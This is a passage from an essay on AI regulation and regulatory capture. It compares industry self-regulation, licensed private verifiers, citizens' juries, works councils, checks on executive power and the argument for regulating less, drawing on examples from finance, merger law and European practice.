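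Supporters think this kind of body could keep up with the technology. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model* argues that every kind of regulation risks commercial capture, and that a formal process is better than opaque lobbying. This is a fair point, because outsiders can compare the final rule with the published draft and the comments on it.

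Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, concludes from the experience of finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us* that self-regulation can be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. His colleague Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, wants public control, with workers and civil society taking part.

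The history of finance supports Steele's caution. The Cato Institute, though open to the model, notes that gaps in self-regulation led Congress to strengthen the SEC in 1975. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who had kept trading costs artificially high. The settlement led to a board with more public members than industry members. FINRA has now asked the SEC to allow an industry majority again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026).

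An AI version would probably be easier to capture than FINRA. Because thousands of brokerages fund FINRA, few can threaten its budget, but a frontier AI body might depend on half a dozen developers. It would also need a supervisor as experienced as the SEC, and no American agency has that much experience with AI. If the supervisor answered closely to the president, the distance Gadinis wants would largely disappear. *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust law as another limit, because competitors who agree on rules for their industry may be colluding.

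### Licensed private verifiers

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a different division of work. Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents.
2. It licenses private firms to write detailed rules and check compliance.
3. Each developer has to buy this service from one of the firms.
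4. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of a firm whose clients do badly.

Competition should encourage the firms to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the government's target. It could also encourage them to be lenient, since the developer chooses among them. The fourth step has to prevent this leniency, and it depends on how often the harm occurs.

Suppose each of a strict firm's clients has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, and each of a lax firm's clients has a 2% chance. If each firm oversees five developers for five years, the strict firm has a 78% chance of a clean record and the lax firm has a 60% chance. The government usually couldn't tell which firm was lax. Hiring software makes thousands of decisions a year, so poor results would show up much sooner if the government could get the data.

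California's new scheme for approving evaluators doesn't require developers to use them, so a developer that expects a bad result can avoid being evaluated.

### Letting affected people decide

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen largely by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations. A company can't easily lobby the members beforehand because nobody knows who they will be. But the organisers choose the question and the experts, and they or the government usually decide what to do with the recommendations.

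In 2019 the British data protection regulator, the ICO, helped to run two citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester. Each had 18 members, who spent five days considering how far AI decisions should be explained if explanations made them less accurate. The juries put accuracy first in medical cases, such as diagnosing strokes, but gave explanations much more weight in recruitment and criminal justice.

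The ICO used the findings in its 2020 guidance, written with the Alan Turing Institute, which told organisations to fit their explanations to the situation. But the guidance was not binding, so an employer could ignore it, and nobody had asked the juries whether employers should use such software at all. Governments can also drop recommendations they dislike. French president Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others.

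In Germany, where employees have elected a works council, the employer needs its consent for guidelines on whom to hire, including guidelines that AI helped to write. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A council at the warehouse could have challenged a guideline that ruled out everyone below 70. But the council represents people who already work there, so the rejected applicant would have no vote.

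Companies can capture elected representatives too. In 2007 a German court convicted Volkswagen's former head of personnel, Peter Hartz, over illegal payments that included almost €2 million in bonuses to the head of the company's works council, which employees elect. Like a works council, Meta's Oversight Board has binding powers, but users don't elect its members.

### Limits on executive power

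The designs above mostly restrain companies. Restraining a president or minister requires rules that still work when the government wants to evade them.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | How a government could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Treating a critic worse than its rivals | Write criteria vague enough to fit anyone |
| Time limits | Punishing a company by delay | Press the company to "agree" to wait |
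| Judicial review | Acting without evidence or a hearing | Invoke urgency or secrecy |
| Legislative override | Using a power that lawmakers oppose | Veto their decision |

American merger law shows how to make a time limit effective. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more documents, but they must eventually either persuade a court to block the merger or let it go ahead. Trump's order on frontier models also mentions 30 days, but it doesn't say that the developer may release the model when that period ends.

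A similar rule for AI would make it harder to hold a model back for political reasons. It could also allow a dangerous model to be released because an understaffed agency ran out of time, so the agency would need a quick way to ask a judge for an extension. Companies might still agree to unofficial delays, as many merging companies do, because they will have to deal with the same officials again.

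Courts are better at enforcing fair procedure than at judging a security risk. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. An appeals court ruled two years later that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. But the court did not review Obama's conclusion that the projects were a threat. An AI developer with the same right could at least correct a factual mistake before the government took its model off the market.

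Lawmakers can find it very hard to take back a power they have given away. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed both votes, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

An expiry date puts the burden on the president instead, because the power ends unless Congress votes to renew it. Several surveillance powers from the Patriot Act lapsed this way in March 2020. Gridlock can end a useful power as easily as an abused one, and lawmakers may renew a power without examining how officials have used it. Still, an expiry date would be a much stronger check on a power to hold back AI models than a right to object would be.

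### The case for regulating less

If every design can be captured, it may be better to create fewer powers worth capturing. Wansley explains in the Administrative Law Review that some scholars come close to treating all legislation as wasteful favour-seeking and giving up on regulation in the public interest, while others think the influence of interest groups is greatly exaggerated.

The argument for regulating less is partly that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small developers. A $1 million audit would take 10% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 million a year, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. A large company may therefore welcome a costly rule, as the railways welcomed the limits on lorries that Stigler studied. If the rule drives out smaller rivals, customers have fewer alternatives and the large company gains more influence over the regulator.

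This is a strong objection to imposing the same audit on every seller of hiring software. It is weaker for frontier models, because training one already costs far more than an audit. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, as California largely does, though a small developer's software can still seriously harm the people it scores.

The main argument against repealing captured rules is that companies often want weak rules or none, as in the corrosive capture that Carpenter and Moss describe. Repealing a rule that companies have weakened might give them what they wanted. A partly captured rule can also be better than none. New York's bias audits have serious gaps, but without them the public would not have seen the low impact ratios that some employers published.

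The argument is stronger when the concern is capture by the state, since officials can't abuse a licensing power that nobody has created. But they can use older powers, as they did with procurement law and export controls against Anthropic. Fewer AI rules would not have prevented either action.
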